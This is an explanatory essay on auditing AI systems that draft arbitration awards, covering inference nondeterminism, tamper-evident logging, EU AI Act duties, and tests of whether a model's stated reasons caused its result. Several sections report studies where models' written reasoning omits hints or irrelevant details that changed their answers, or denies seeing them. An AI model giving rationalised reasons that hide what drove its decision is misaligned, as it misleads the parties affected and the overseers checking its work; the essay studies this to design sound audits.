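Some of the variation in a language model's output is deliberate. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores the candidates for each position, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks one other than the top scorer. In practice, output still varies at temperature zero, even though always picking the top scorer should prevent this, as *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains.

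The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the last digit. Ordinary software gives 0.6 for 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3), but 0.6000000000000001 for (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that the calculation may be repeatable for a given batch, but users cannot choose which batch their request joins. An arbitrator's draft may therefore depend slightly on how busy the server was.

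Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured the effect of batching on small models. They ran the same texts through one model, first each text alone and then in a batch of 32. Over 32,640 steps, the top-scoring token changed 62 times, or 0.19% of the time. It never changed between two runs of each text alone. All 62 changes came at steps where the two leading tokens had almost equal scores.

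One changed token can change the rest of a text. When the pair had a small model write out answers to school maths problems, 53.8% of the answers differed somewhere between the two conditions. Special training reduced this to 38.1% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the problem is especially pronounced in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The number and version of the chips also affected the output.

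Many of these differences will be harmless changes of wording, but some can change the answer to a legal question. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) showed this in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, using 500 questions taken from real cases. At temperature zero, leading models of 2024 sometimes favored different parties when given the identical question more than once. Those models are now obsolete, so the finding doesn't show how often current ones do this.

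Whoever runs the model can remove the rounding problem. Thinking Machines Lab wrote routines that give the same result whatever the batch size, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running models, built on them. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty report that such routines cut speed by about half. In their test, storing numbers at higher precision also eliminated the changes, but took roughly twice the memory and computation.

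They also found that one model gave identical results at every batch size they tried with texts of 512 tokens, but with texts of 384 tokens the results differed in the smaller batches. A supplier that tested only one length could mistakenly report, in good faith, that its system always gives the same result for the same text.

Replaying a decision requires the model that produced it. An institution that runs an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, can archive those files and the software that runs them, but one that rents a hosted model depends on the provider to keep it available. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that providers may replace a model with a new version under the same name without telling users. Providers also retire old models. An auditor who examines a two-year-old award may therefore be unable to rerun the model that was used.

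A contract can fix the model to a dated version and require notice before the provider withdraws it. This prevents unannounced changes, but the rounding differences remain and the version lasts only as long as the provider keeps it running. An auditor can also run the case repeatedly to see how much the outcome varies. If the model rejected the owner's delay claim in seven of 20 runs of the invented case, the decision the arbitrator signed was much closer than the draft suggested. But repeated runs cannot show which output the arbitrator saw or expose a mistake common to every run. For example, without the email, the model could refuse the $9,000 all 20 times.

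The record therefore has to contain the original outputs, stored so that later changes are detectable. Ojewale and colleagues use a hash chain, in which the software computes each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it. Anyone who alters an old entry breaks the chain from that point on, unless they also recompute every later hash. Someone who controls the whole log can do this, or can cut off its last entries, and leave a chain that still looks intact. Recomputing a plain chain therefore cannot confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log, although Ojewale and colleagues write that it can. The institution can close this gap by regularly depositing the latest hash with an outsider, and Ojewale and colleagues suggest external timestamping for some settings. Even then, the chain protects only what was entered in it, so the entry for exhibit 14 would still have been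 blank.

### The AI Act's logging duty

EU law will require far less than the record described here. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk AI systems must be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article does not list which fields to log for dispute resolution.

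The law sets a minimum for what logs must include when a system performs remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The law sets no such minimum for a system that drafts judgments, although who checked the output is the central question there too.

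The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026) classify a tool that drafts court decisions as high-risk, even if it handles only small claims. They exclude a tool that only builds a chronology from the evidence, on the reasoning that it organises the material without evaluating it. That exclusion seems too lax, given that the wrong date in the invented roofing case came from a timeline. The draft requires a system that combines several functions to be assessed as a whole, so a timeline inside a drafting tool would probably count as high-risk, while the same timeline sold separately would not.

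Organisations that use a high-risk system must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The same minimum applies to suppliers, according to *Article 19* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Six months is short for a legal dispute. In the Quebec case, about nine months passed between the arbitration hearing and the judgment annulling the award. A sensible institution would keep the record until the deadline for challenging the award has passed, and stop all deletion once a party brings a challenge.

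These duties begin only on 2 December 2027, so until then an institution has to get what it needs by contract. The amended Act on EUR-Lex will help with one part of this by requiring the supplier of a high-risk system and the company whose model it uses to agree in writing on the information and technical access the supplier needs to comply. That agreement is a good place to specify which model version the system uses and how long that version will remain available.

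### What a full record costs

Parties often choose arbitration to keep their affairs private, and a full record creates more copies of their contracts, prices and personal data. Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging metadata in preference to raw text, and using hashes and redacted summaries that point to fuller records under tighter control. Such a log would not be enough by itself here, since nobody can read an approval from a hash. The institution could instead keep each document once, in the case file, and have the log refer to it by its hash. After the institution deletes the file, a party that kept a copy could still use the logged hash to prove that the copy matches the original.

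The conflict with secret deliberations is harder to resolve. The worked examples in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* are a bank's mortgage chatbot and a hospital's note-writing assistant, and neither raises this problem. Suppose the arbitrator in the trench case first rejected the owner's delay claim, typed a paragraph explaining why, and deleted it an hour later. The edit history would preserve the hesitation that secrecy protects. With three arbitrators, it could also show who had disagreed with whom. Arbitrators who expect the losing party to read all this may work through their doubts on paper instead, where no software can record them.

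Most of the record (the files, passages, versions, settings and database lookups) concerns the software, so an institution can disclose it without revealing the arbitrator's deliberations. A list of the documents the arbitrator opened is more sensitive, but it mainly shows whether a review took place. The edits and the reasons for them do need protection. The institution could encrypt them and give the key to a third party. If someone challenged the award, a court could appoint an independent person to answer narrow questions, such as whether the arbitrator opened exhibit 14 or changed any finding before signing.

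It is unclear whether courts would accept that arrangement. Arbitrators' reasons for rejecting a draft are also probably the best material for improving the system, and sealing them keeps them from the people who could use them. Labelling each edit as a matter of fact, law, arithmetic or wording would give those people some of that information.

A detailed log also lets an institution monitor its reviewers. It could show how long each arbitrator takes and how often each one rejects the software's proposals. The American Arbitration Association both runs its software and supplies the arbitrators from its own roster, so an arbitrator who hopes for more cases might prefer not to stand out. There is no evidence that the association uses its logs this way, but the people who make appointments do not need to see individual figures. Ojewale and colleagues warn against letting logs legitimise the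 surveillance of workers, and recommend making access to the logs auditable as well.

Reviewers may also start working to make the log look good. Verma and colleagues quote the accounting scholar Michael Power, who called an audit "an active process of making things auditable". An arbitrator who knows that the platform times each exhibit can leave one open without reading it. An arbitrator who has to justify accepting each finding can paste "reviewed and agreed" each time. If the institution counts entries, both will look diligent. Requiring each reason to cite a page makes it harder to fake and easier to check. Before accepting that there was no written approval, an arbitrator would have had to name the exhibits that might contain one, and that could have led to the photograph.

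### Obstacles beyond the single case

Verma and colleagues group the obstacles to auditing AI into technical, organisational, methodological and regulatory ones. On the organisational side, developers tend to treat documentation as slow and optional, and companies sometimes invoke trade secrets to keep auditors out. Courts and arbitral institutions are better placed than most because they already keep case files and number their exhibits. But they lack the software's part of the record, and a supplier may hold much of it.

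Audit methods and rules are also immature. Verma and colleagues cite interviews with 35 auditors, which found many tools for evaluating AI but too little support for holding anyone accountable. Without common metrics, an auditor cannot easily compare two institutions even if both keep good records. Regulations state general principles that developers and auditors struggle to put into practice, and openness conflicts with security and intellectual property. Article 12 is too general, since a supplier could satisfy it with a log that omits the passages passed to the model.

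The technical obstacle is that the model is opaque, more so when the provider withholds the training data and restricts access. An auditor can still find many mistakes. The auditor in the trench case found the missing email without knowing how the model worked. Opacity becomes a problem when everything else in the record is in order, because, as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge, an audit trail shows the sequence of events but not what caused them. If the model had received the owner's email and still refused the $9,000, the auditor could prove that the finding was wrong, but would have only the reasons stated in the draft to explain how the model reached it, and those may not be the real ones.

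## Testing whether the stated reasons produced the result

An auditor who wants to know whether a draft's stated reasons are the real ones has to experiment on the system itself.

### Justification, cause and plausibility

Suppose the software in the invented roofing dispute reads the owner's email correctly. The owner complained on 20 May, five days after the contract's deadline, so the draft does not deduct $6,000 for defects. In law, the missed deadline fully justifies that result. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) describes a legal justification as a chain of official acts that created, changed or interpreted a rule and so give the answer its force. A lawyer can check such a chain without knowing anything about the model.

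Suppose an auditor removes a well-known law firm's letterhead from the roofer's submission and reruns the case several times, and the model now allows the deduction every time, even though the email is still late. The missed deadline justified the original result, so the draft's reasons were sound. They were not faithful, though, because they left out the letterhead, which helped cause that result.

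An explanation can also read well without being sound or faithful. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) calls explanations "rationalized" when they persuade people but cite features that did not cause the decision. Careful reading catches some bad explanations. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares two written explanations that both give a heart patient the correct stroke-risk score of 2. One applies each rule to the right evidence, but the other contains four errors, such as inferring high blood pressure from a kidney test when the doctor's note already recorded it. A specialist would notice those errors, but no specialist could detect the letterhead's influence by reading the roofing draft, because everything in the draft is correct.

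The roofer deserved to win this point, so the letterhead did no harm. It could do harm in the next case if the complaint is on time. The arbitrator will check the dates because the draft cites them, but will have no reason to consider the letterhead.

### Why sound reasoning can leave out a cause

A language model computes each token from all the text before it, including its instructions, the case file and what it has written so far. A letterhead can therefore make "refuse the deduction" more likely even if the model never mentions the letterhead. Once the opening sentences favour refusal, the model continues with text that fits them. Because it learned to write from legal documents, which cite deadlines rather than letterheads, it may give a deadline as the reason.

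In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, decide pairs of loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In one pair, it rejected one version on the grounds that the debt was too high for the income, and approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debt. Either argument would satisfy a reviewer who saw only one of the applications. Over 2,500 applications, the versions that mentioned a minority religion were approved 3.7 percentage points more often. When the two versions received different decisions, the reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time.

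If a model's stated reasons omit a factor that affected the result, the omission may be unintentional, because nothing in how the model works guarantees that the reasons it gives are complete.

### Planting an irrelevant detail

The usual test is to add a detail that should make no difference and check whether the result changes. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, credits the method to Miles Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added biasing features to prompts, such as by attributing an answer to an authority figure. The models' answers shifted, but their written reasoning never mentioned the features. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) notes that later researchers recorded models denying they had seen a hint that they had used.

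In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models that write out long working before they answer. They planted six types of hint in multiple-choice questions. According to Young's summary, when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its working 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Working that left the hint out tended to be longer than working that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that the working discloses what changed the answer.

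An institution can run the same test on its own drafting system:

1. Choose closed cases and a detail that the law treats as irrelevant, such as a letterhead.
2. Run every case without the detail.
3. Run every case again without it, and count the results that change by chance.
4. Add the detail to an exhibit, run every case once more, and count the results that move in the direction it suggests.
5. Read the reasons for those changed results, and count how many cite the detail.

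The faithfulness score is the share of changed results whose reasons mention the detail. In a hypothetical test of 200 cases, the letterhead changes 40 results in favour of the party that has it, and the reasons mention the letterhead in 10 of those 40. The score is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%.

Suppose 12 of the 200 results moved in the same direction in the plain reruns, where nobody had changed anything. About 12 of the 40 changes would probably have happened anyway, which leaves 28 that the letterhead explains. If all 10 mentions are among those 28, the score rises to 10 ÷ 28 = 36%. Counting chance changes makes a system look less faithful than it is, because the system cannot truthfully cite a letterhead that had no effect.

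The estimate of 28 has a 95% interval of roughly 15 to 41 if we treat the two sets of runs as independent samples, so the score could be anything from a quarter to two-thirds. Two hundred cases are enough to show that the letterhead matters, but not to rank two suppliers with scores of 30% and 40%.

The institution should also calculate how often the detail changes a result without appearing in the reasons. Here, 30 unmentioned changes minus 12 chance changes leaves 18 cases in 200 (9%). Most parties would be better off with a system that changed only four results, even if it never mentioned the letterhead. That system would score 0% for faithfulness, but the letterhead would have an unmentioned effect on the result in at most 2% of cases.

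A test made up of easy cases will also miss most of the effect of a detail such as a letterhead. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, asked three small models the same questions 200 to 500 times, with and without a line such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)". On average, the line multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by about the same factor whether the model had been doubtful or fairly sure. If a letterhead triples a party's odds of winning, a 50% chance rises to 75%, but a 90% chance rises only to 96%.

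Some researchers object to the score itself. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) states in its subtitle that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Any explanation leaves things out, and the steps a model writes down may all have contributed to its answer. That is a fair defence of a maths tutor, but in a dispute the losing party most needs to know about any irrelevant detail that changed who won.

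### What the 2026 tests found

Young repeated the Anthropic experiment on 12 open-weight models and collected 10,276 answers that had switched to the hinted option. Another model classified the stated reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these answers, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Young compared each answer with only one run without the hint, so some of these changes probably happened by chance.

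The score also depends heavily on how researchers count acknowledgements. A different automatic classifier gave 82.6% for the same answers. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its score in the Anthropic study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a looser standard for acknowledging them, and possible updates to the model. A supplier's claim that its system is "75% faithful" therefore means little unless the supplier also states which hints it used and how it counted acknowledgements.

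How often the working acknowledged a hint also depended on the type of hint. The rate was 79.4% when the hint was presented as coming from a stolen answer key, 53.9% when it was presented as a quote from a Stanford professor, and 35.5%, the lowest, when it was presented as the model's own earlier answer. A system that redrafts an award after reading its own earlier draft is in much the same position as the model in that last case.

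Young's most useful result for dispute resolution is the difference between the working and the final answer. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of workings contained an acknowledgement, but only 28.6% of the answers shown to the user did. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Parties to a dispute read the AI-drafted award, which contains brief reasons under the American Arbitration Association's process. An institution that tests only the working could report a high score for text that no party sees.

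Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, subtracted the effect of chance as described above. They tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on science questions that each model could already answer, and planted a wrong answer in the data around the question. Beyond chance, the models followed the planted answer without saying so in 3% to 38% of cases, with GPT-5.5 the highest. The AI Arbitrator also uses OpenAI's models, but a construction file differs too much from a science quiz with a planted answer for GPT-5.5's figure to apply.

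The same experiment also supports reading a model's written reasoning. In some versions, the model could find the planted answer only by doing a calculation, such as turning letters into numbers, adding them and taking a remainder. In these versions, most of the models followed the planted answer without saying so at a rate barely above chance. One explanation is that a model cannot do a long calculation in a single internal pass, so it has to write the steps down. Dhoot and his co-authors cannot rule out that the models were simply less willing to use the planted answer once they had spelled it out.

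If the first explanation is right, a reviewer can put some trust in the working a model shows for an interest calculation or a long chain of dates. That working does not protect against the influence of a letterhead, a sympathetic claimant or a foreign-sounding name, because a model can respond to any of these without calculating anything.

Where and how a detail reaches a model also affects whether its working records the detail's influence. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues …*, gave 15 open-weight models signs of a person's political or ethical leanings before asking them to take a position. The signs came either in the user's message or through a software tool, and either as a plain summary or as raw emails and notes. In all 15 models, the working was less likely to record a decision to tailor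 the answer when the signs came through a tool, and also when they were raw. A drafting system gets raw exhibits through retrieval software, so both conditions apply to it. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between message and tool by at most seven percentage points.

Gema and colleagues count a working only if it contains a stated intention to tailor the answer. A working can mention someone's preference once and be shaped by it throughout without containing such a statement. Step 5 of the procedure needs an equally strict rule, because every draft that describes the roofer's submission might happen to name the law firm.

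### Removing clauses and changing facts

Planting a detail shows whether something unmentioned affected the result, but to find out whether the draft's stated reasons had any effect, the auditor has to remove them.

To test a cited exhibit, the auditor deletes it, leaves everything else alone, and runs both versions many times. The deletion has to happen at intake, because if the auditor removes an email from the exhibits but leaves it in the timeline, the model will still have its contents. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) run each version of a prompt 30 times in *Would this change your answer?*. In one of their examples, a model misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 runs, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed two variables, a difference too large to plausibly be chance.

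*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) tests whether a system that sorts money-laundering alerts updates its explanation and citations when a critical piece of evidence is removed. A version that only retrieved evidence scored 0.57 out of 1. One that also checked its explanations against altered cases scored 0.76, so builders can improve a system's performance on this test.

An unchanged result is harder to interpret. Suppose a draft decision denies payment for an extra trench on the grounds that the owner never approved it in writing and the subcontractor claimed too late. The auditor removes the clause requiring written approval, and the model still denies payment. The clause may have had no effect, or lateness may have been enough by itself. The auditor therefore has to remove both grounds and then restore each one alone. If the model awards payment with both removed and denies it with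 either one present, each ground was sufficient and the draft was right to cite both. Testing every combination takes four versions of the file for two grounds and 32 for five. At 30 runs per version, five grounds require 960 runs.

When failing any one condition defeats a claim, a refusal often has more than one ground. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, encoded the US rules on who can enter public housing and worked through every combination of facts they allow. Of the 2,292 combinations that lead to a refusal, 2,204 have at least two independent grounds. Removing one ground would therefore rarely change the answer, though these are possible combinations, not real applicants. One family in the study had too many assets and owned a suitable home, but the model's explanation mentioned only the assets. The explanation was true, but the family would be refused again if it reduced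 its assets and reapplied.

Removing a private contract clause from the file is a better test than removing a well-known statute, because a model that learned the statute in training can still use it.

Changing a decisive fact avoids some of these difficulties. The auditor moves the owner's complaint in the roofing case from 20 May to 10 May, changes nothing else, and checks whether the model now considers the deduction. If it still refuses because the complaint was late, the auditor has found a clear mistake. If it still refuses but gives a new reason, the date probably had little effect on the first draft, unless the new reason would also have justified the first refusal. For *JPO* (2026), legal collaborators edited 500 criminal cases this way, changing one fact, such as the quantity of drugs or the grade of an injury, so that the outcome should flip.

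*JPO* also reports that when its developers had a model explain judgments it had already seen, the model worked backwards from the result. This failure is relevant to the Shenzhen court, where a model writes reasons for a decision the judge has already reached. Such an explanation can only be a guess at what moved the judge, however good its legal argument.

### An experiment with legal authorities

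In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested whether models that cite a legal authority depend on it. They used seven open-weight models, all much smaller than the leading commercial ones. In one task, a model read the facts of a human rights case, decided whether a particular article of the European Convention on Human Rights had been violated, and named the authority it relied on. The researchers then kept the facts the same but asked about an unrelated article, such as the ban on torture instead of the right to private life.

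Across four sets of tasks, the models named the correct authority in 67% to 100% of answers. When the article changed from private life to torture, only 31% to 59% of verdicts changed, depending on the model. Some of those changes may have been noise, since rewording the question without changing the article altered 14% to 23% of verdicts.

An unchanged verdict can be correct, because the same facts may violate both articles or neither. Sadhu and his co-authors therefore repeated the test using only cases in which the correct verdicts for the two articles differed. A model that got both right would change its verdict every time. The five models in this part of the test changed their verdicts in 21% to 53% of cases.

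Ordinary mistakes explain some of that shortfall. If a model answers each question correctly 80% of the time, and its mistakes on the two questions are unrelated, its verdicts will differ in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of these cases. The models' accuracy in the original test ranged from 48% to 89%, which gives 50% to 80% by the same calculation. The observed figures are lower, so the models seem to have relied on the facts and given too little weight to which article they were applying. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only about 30 cases per model.

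In another task, the researchers replaced the name of a cited US precedent with "Doe v. Roe" and left the surrounding passage alone. The models changed their answer in at most 22% of cases. This result is easier to excuse than the earlier ones because the passage often still contained the rule, and a good lawyer would not change an answer just because a case had a new name. The researchers acknowledge that the citation may have been redundant.

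The experiment still undermines the common shortcut of checking only that an authority exists and supports the point, because this does not show that the model's result depended on it.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it works. If they could read the cause of a result directly from these numbers, they would not have to infer it from reruns.

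Sadhu and his co-authors tried this on their legal tasks. They translated the activations at the end of each sentence of the working into a provisional verdict, then looked for the sentence after which that verdict stopped changing. In the human rights cases, the models always named the article before the verdict settled. This offers limited reassurance, because the instructions required the models to name an authority, and they usually did so in their opening sentence. The method could not detect a verdict that had formed before the end of that sentence. It also cannot show what caused a verdict to settle.

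Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that turn activations into descriptions or labelled features. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript from another model and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked it to predict whether the change would alter that model's behaviour. None of the tools made the predictions more accurate. The descriptions usually covered both the feature and the behaviour, but one tool's descriptions named the feature as the cause in only 0.6% of the cases where it was.

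The models examined in the main tests had 8 billion and 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Similar tools helped investigators in earlier studies of models that researchers had deliberately trained to hide a habit, so they may also help find a habit that a supplier introduced by accident when training a model on past awards. Karvonen and colleagues left out methods that alter activations during a run, although these could in principle show causes more directly.

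Rerunning the case with an altered file is currently the better method for an individual legal decision. It directly tests what caused the decision, and it works on a hosted model whose activations the institution cannot see. It is also cheap. An automated investigation of one behaviour cost Karvonen and colleagues about one or two dollars.

### Systems that reason by explicit rules

A different approach is to make the reasons produce the result. Someone writes the rules as a program, the program applies them to the facts, and the explanation lists the rules that applied. British Columbia's Solution Explorer guides its users this way. Young describes a newer variant in which a language model translates the question into a program and ordinary software runs it, so the program's steps actually produce the answer. However, Young notes that many open-ended questions cannot be translated into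 a program.

Arunkumar's public-housing program can list every independent ground for a refusal. No experiment on a language model can guarantee a complete list. To make this possible, Arunkumar simplified the regulations to ten facts with a few possible values each, and kept a list of the provisions he left out. His version of the US food assistance rules is also limited to people who live alone.

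A construction contract would be harder to encode. A program can calculate whether a complaint came within 14 days or how much interest is due, but it cannot determine whether a roof was "substantially complete" until someone has settled what that means in this dispute. If a language model supplies the answer, it is again uncertain whether the stated reasons produced it. An encoded rule also doesn't protect against bad input. In the original roofing example, a perfect deadline rule applied to the wrong date of 10 May would have allowed the deduction, and the explanation would have accurately described how the rule reached that result.

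Argument-based systems allow for more disagreement. They record each claim with the points that support or attack it, then work out which claims survive. In the trench case, the demand for $9,000 faces the objection that the owner never approved the work, and the photographed email defeats that objection. A reviewer could see that removing the email changes the result. But someone still has to enter the email into the structure, and the software in the trench case never read it. *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (Kardeş, Göksu and Yaylalı, 2026) proposes linking rules, documents and precedents in an explicit network of legal concepts, and sketches how it would apply to an arbitration file. How well such a network works on real files needs to be tested.

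Combining the two methods introduces another risk if a language model writes up the program's decision, because the explanation may omit facts that determined it. When Arunkumar gave Gemma-4-31B the rules, 97% of its explanations cited enough facts that changing them would reverse the refusal. When the model saw only the application and the outcome, this fell to 58%. The program should therefore pass on its complete list of grounds, and the model should only put them into readable sentences.

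A sensible approach would be to use a program for deadlines, caps and interest, and the model for the rest. The tests for planted details and altered facts could then concentrate on the model's findings.

### Are judges' reasons any different?

Judges also write their reasons after forming a view, and may not know everything that influenced them. *Judge AI* (2026) revisits an experiment in which Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had judges decide an appeal in a war crimes case. The researchers varied the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. Sympathy affected the judges' decisions, but none of their written reasons mentioned it, so the judges would score 0% on the test described above. In three instances, the decision did not match the reasoning.

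The legal system tolerates this because a duty to give reasons is mainly a duty to justify the result. An appeal court asks whether the reasons support the result and seldom asks what the judge was thinking. On that view, a draft by software is as good as a judgment if its reasons are as sound, and requiring those reasons to be the ones that produced the result holds software to a standard that no court meets.

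The argument works for a single decision that somebody has properly checked. If an arbitrator reads the roofing file, confirms that the complaint was late and refuses the deduction, the owner has no more reason to complain about hidden influences on the model's output than about a judge's hidden motives.

It works less well for a system that handles thousands of cases. One judge may favour big law firms while another distrusts them, and on a panel or on appeal their leanings can partly cancel out. A model that favours big firms will tend to do so in every decision it drafts. Reviewers will not notice the pattern, because each sees a different case with a good reason given for the result.

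Writing may also discipline a judge, as Justice Sheehan argued in the ARIHQ case, but it does not always discipline a model. The results of Dhoot and his co-authors suggest that writing out a calculation may have a similar effect on a model. The loan decisions suggest that writing out reasons for a judgment call does not necessarily have that effect, since the model found a respectable argument for whichever answer it gave.

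The comparison also leaves out the arbitrator who signs the draft. Signing makes the reasons in the award the arbitrator's, but the draft may be one cause of the arbitrator's decision. Parties who use the AI Arbitrator know that software proposed a result, but they never see the proposal. Their award may therefore omit an important cause of the decision that the association could easily disclose.

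Before using a drafting system on live disputes, an institution can run it twice on the same 200 cases, with the letterheads removed the second time and no memory of the first run. It can then fix or withdraw a system that fails. Nobody can test a judge this way, because a judge can't be made to forget the first round. But the limits of human self-knowledge do not justify skipping the test for software.

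## Measuring errors and bias before and during use

A drafting system that is unaffected by letterheads can still propose the wrong sum. To find out how often it does, an institution has to run it on many closed disputes and count the mistakes. The main difficulties are agreeing on what counts as a mistake and finding a good answer to compare each draft with.

### Deciding what counts as an error

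The institution should define a material error before anyone sees the results, because afterwards people will be tempted to call an embarrassing mistake minor. A workable definition covers any draft that picks the wrong winner on a claim, gets the sum wrong by more than a set margin (say 5% or $1,000, whichever is larger), relies on an authority that doesn't exist or doesn't support the point, or ignores a document that could change the result. A misspelt name is not material, and a wrong date is material only if it could change the result.

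A test that checks only who won can miss errors in the amount awarded. In the invented trench case, the draft gave the subcontractor $34,000 instead of $43,000. The subcontractor wins either way, so this test would mark the draft correct. *DRAssist* (2025) compares a model's output with reference answers at three levels: the stronger party overall, each demand, and each argument. Scoring each demand would have caught the $9,000 error.

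### Finding cases the model has not seen

If a model was trained on a test case, it may reproduce a memorized result instead of working it out. The construction awards on which the American Arbitration Association trained its system therefore cannot serve as test cases, and other disputes from the same building projects should also be excluded. The company that built the underlying language model may also have trained it on published judgments without disclosing which ones.

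One way to check whether a model relies on its memory of a case is to replace the names and citations with invented ones and see whether accuracy falls. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) did this with 406 multiple-choice questions based on published court opinions. When shown only a case's citation, the models still chose the right answer far more often than the 20% expected by chance, and one was right 71% of the time. They had clearly memorised something about many of the cases. But when they were given the full passage, most models' accuracy depended little on this memory. Inventing the names and citations lowered the accuracy of the specialised decision models by only 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points, though Mistral Small's fell by 5.7.

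Another check compares a model's performance on decisions from before and after its training data ends. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) found no sign that models did better on decisions that could have been in their training data. This limits how much they could have memorised but doesn't rule out memorisation. Arbitral institutions have an advantage here because their awards are mostly confidential.

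Recent cases are the safest to test with because they are the least likely to be in a model's training data. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) used new human rights judgments for this reason, but the model's training data ran to 31 August 2025, later than some of the judgments. Cases that are absent from one model's training data may also be included in its successor's. The law changes as well, and *ChJGBench* (2026), a test of drafting Chinese judgments, proposes drawing a new sample periodically.

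The test files should contain what the parties originally submitted. Copying the facts from the old decision is easier, but judges and arbitrators write up the facts after deciding, and their wording can reveal the result. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), an expert read 1,128 claims taken from UK Employment Tribunal decisions and marked 289 (25.6%) as revealing the outcome. Using the original submissions avoids this problem and also tests whether the software can read the exhibits.

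### Why past awards are a poor answer key

Past arbitration awards are a natural but imperfect answer key, because no appeal court has corrected the arbitrators' mistakes and, on a close question, another arbitrator might have decided the other way. Suppose a hypothetical test has two possible results per case, 10% of past awards are wrong, and the system is right 95% of the time. If the system's mistakes are unrelated to the arbitrators', it will match the award in 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86% of cases. A system that was always right would score 90%, while one that reproduced every award, including the wrong ones, would score 100%.

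Past decisions can also contain bias. Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and changed one legally irrelevant fact at a time, such as the defendant's ethnicity or whether the court broadcast the trial online. They had 16 models choose a sentence for each version and found bias throughout. Models that predicted the real sentences more accurately tended to be more biased. This may be because the real sentences were biased too. If so, an institution that tunes its system to match past awards could make it less fair.

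The institution therefore needs fresh decisions on at least a sample of the cases. Three experienced arbitrators could each decide the same 100 cases from the files, without seeing the draft, the old award or each other's answers. How often they agree with one another shows how often the institution can reasonably expect the system to agree with them.

### Comparing the system with people

Even with fresh decisions, it is easy to make an unfair comparison. In another invented example, each arbitrator reaches the better answer in 85% of cases, and their mistakes are unrelated. Two arbitrators will then agree in 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of cases. The majority of three will be right about 94% of the time, because two who are right can outvote one who is wrong. A system that is also right in 85% of cases will agree with that majority about 81% of the time. An institution that compared the 81% with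 the 74.5% could announce that its system outperformed arbitrators, even though the system was only as accurate as each of them.

Comparing the system with one arbitrator at a time keeps it from falsely appearing to outperform people. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) studied AI models that grade descriptions of software. Some of the models seemed to outperform people, but people did better overall on all three sets of test material when the human baseline was properly matched.

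The American Arbitration Association told Feiner that arbitrators disagree with the AI about as often as with each other. This is the right kind of comparison, but its value depends on whether those arbitrators decided before or after reading the AI's analysis, since an arbitrator who has just read an answer may be inclined to accept it. Equal overall rates could also hide a serious difference. Arbitrators probably disagree with each other mostly on close questions, and a system with the same rate of disagreement would be much worse if it often disagreed with them on clear ones. The institution should therefore look separately at the cases in which all three arbitrators agreed.

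Agreement can also look high because most answers are the same. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) describes an AI grader that agreed with the researchers on 102 of 105 answers. It had marked every answer accurate, including the three that were not. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing the result by one minus the chance agreement. This grader's kappa is zero because it could have reached the same agreement by marking every answer accurate without reading any.

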